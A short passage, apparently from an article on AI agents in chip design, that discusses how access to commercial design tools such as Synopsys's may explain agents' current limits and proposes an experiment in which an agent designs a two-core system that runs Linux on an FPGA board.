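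The two explanations overlap, because a model learns to use commercial tools partly by practising with them. OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools for this purpose as it develops GPT-Synopsys. According to Design & Reuse, customers will be able to buy the model, computing and software licences together, and engineers will still review the results. If agents improve sharply after training on these tools, then a lack of access explains part of what now looks like inability.

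Verkor or the Tokyo team could start a useful experiment on memory systems now. They could ask an agent to design two cores with coherent caches and virtual memory, connect them to the DRAM on an ordinary FPGA board through the maker's ready-made controller, and run Linux on both cores for a few weeks.
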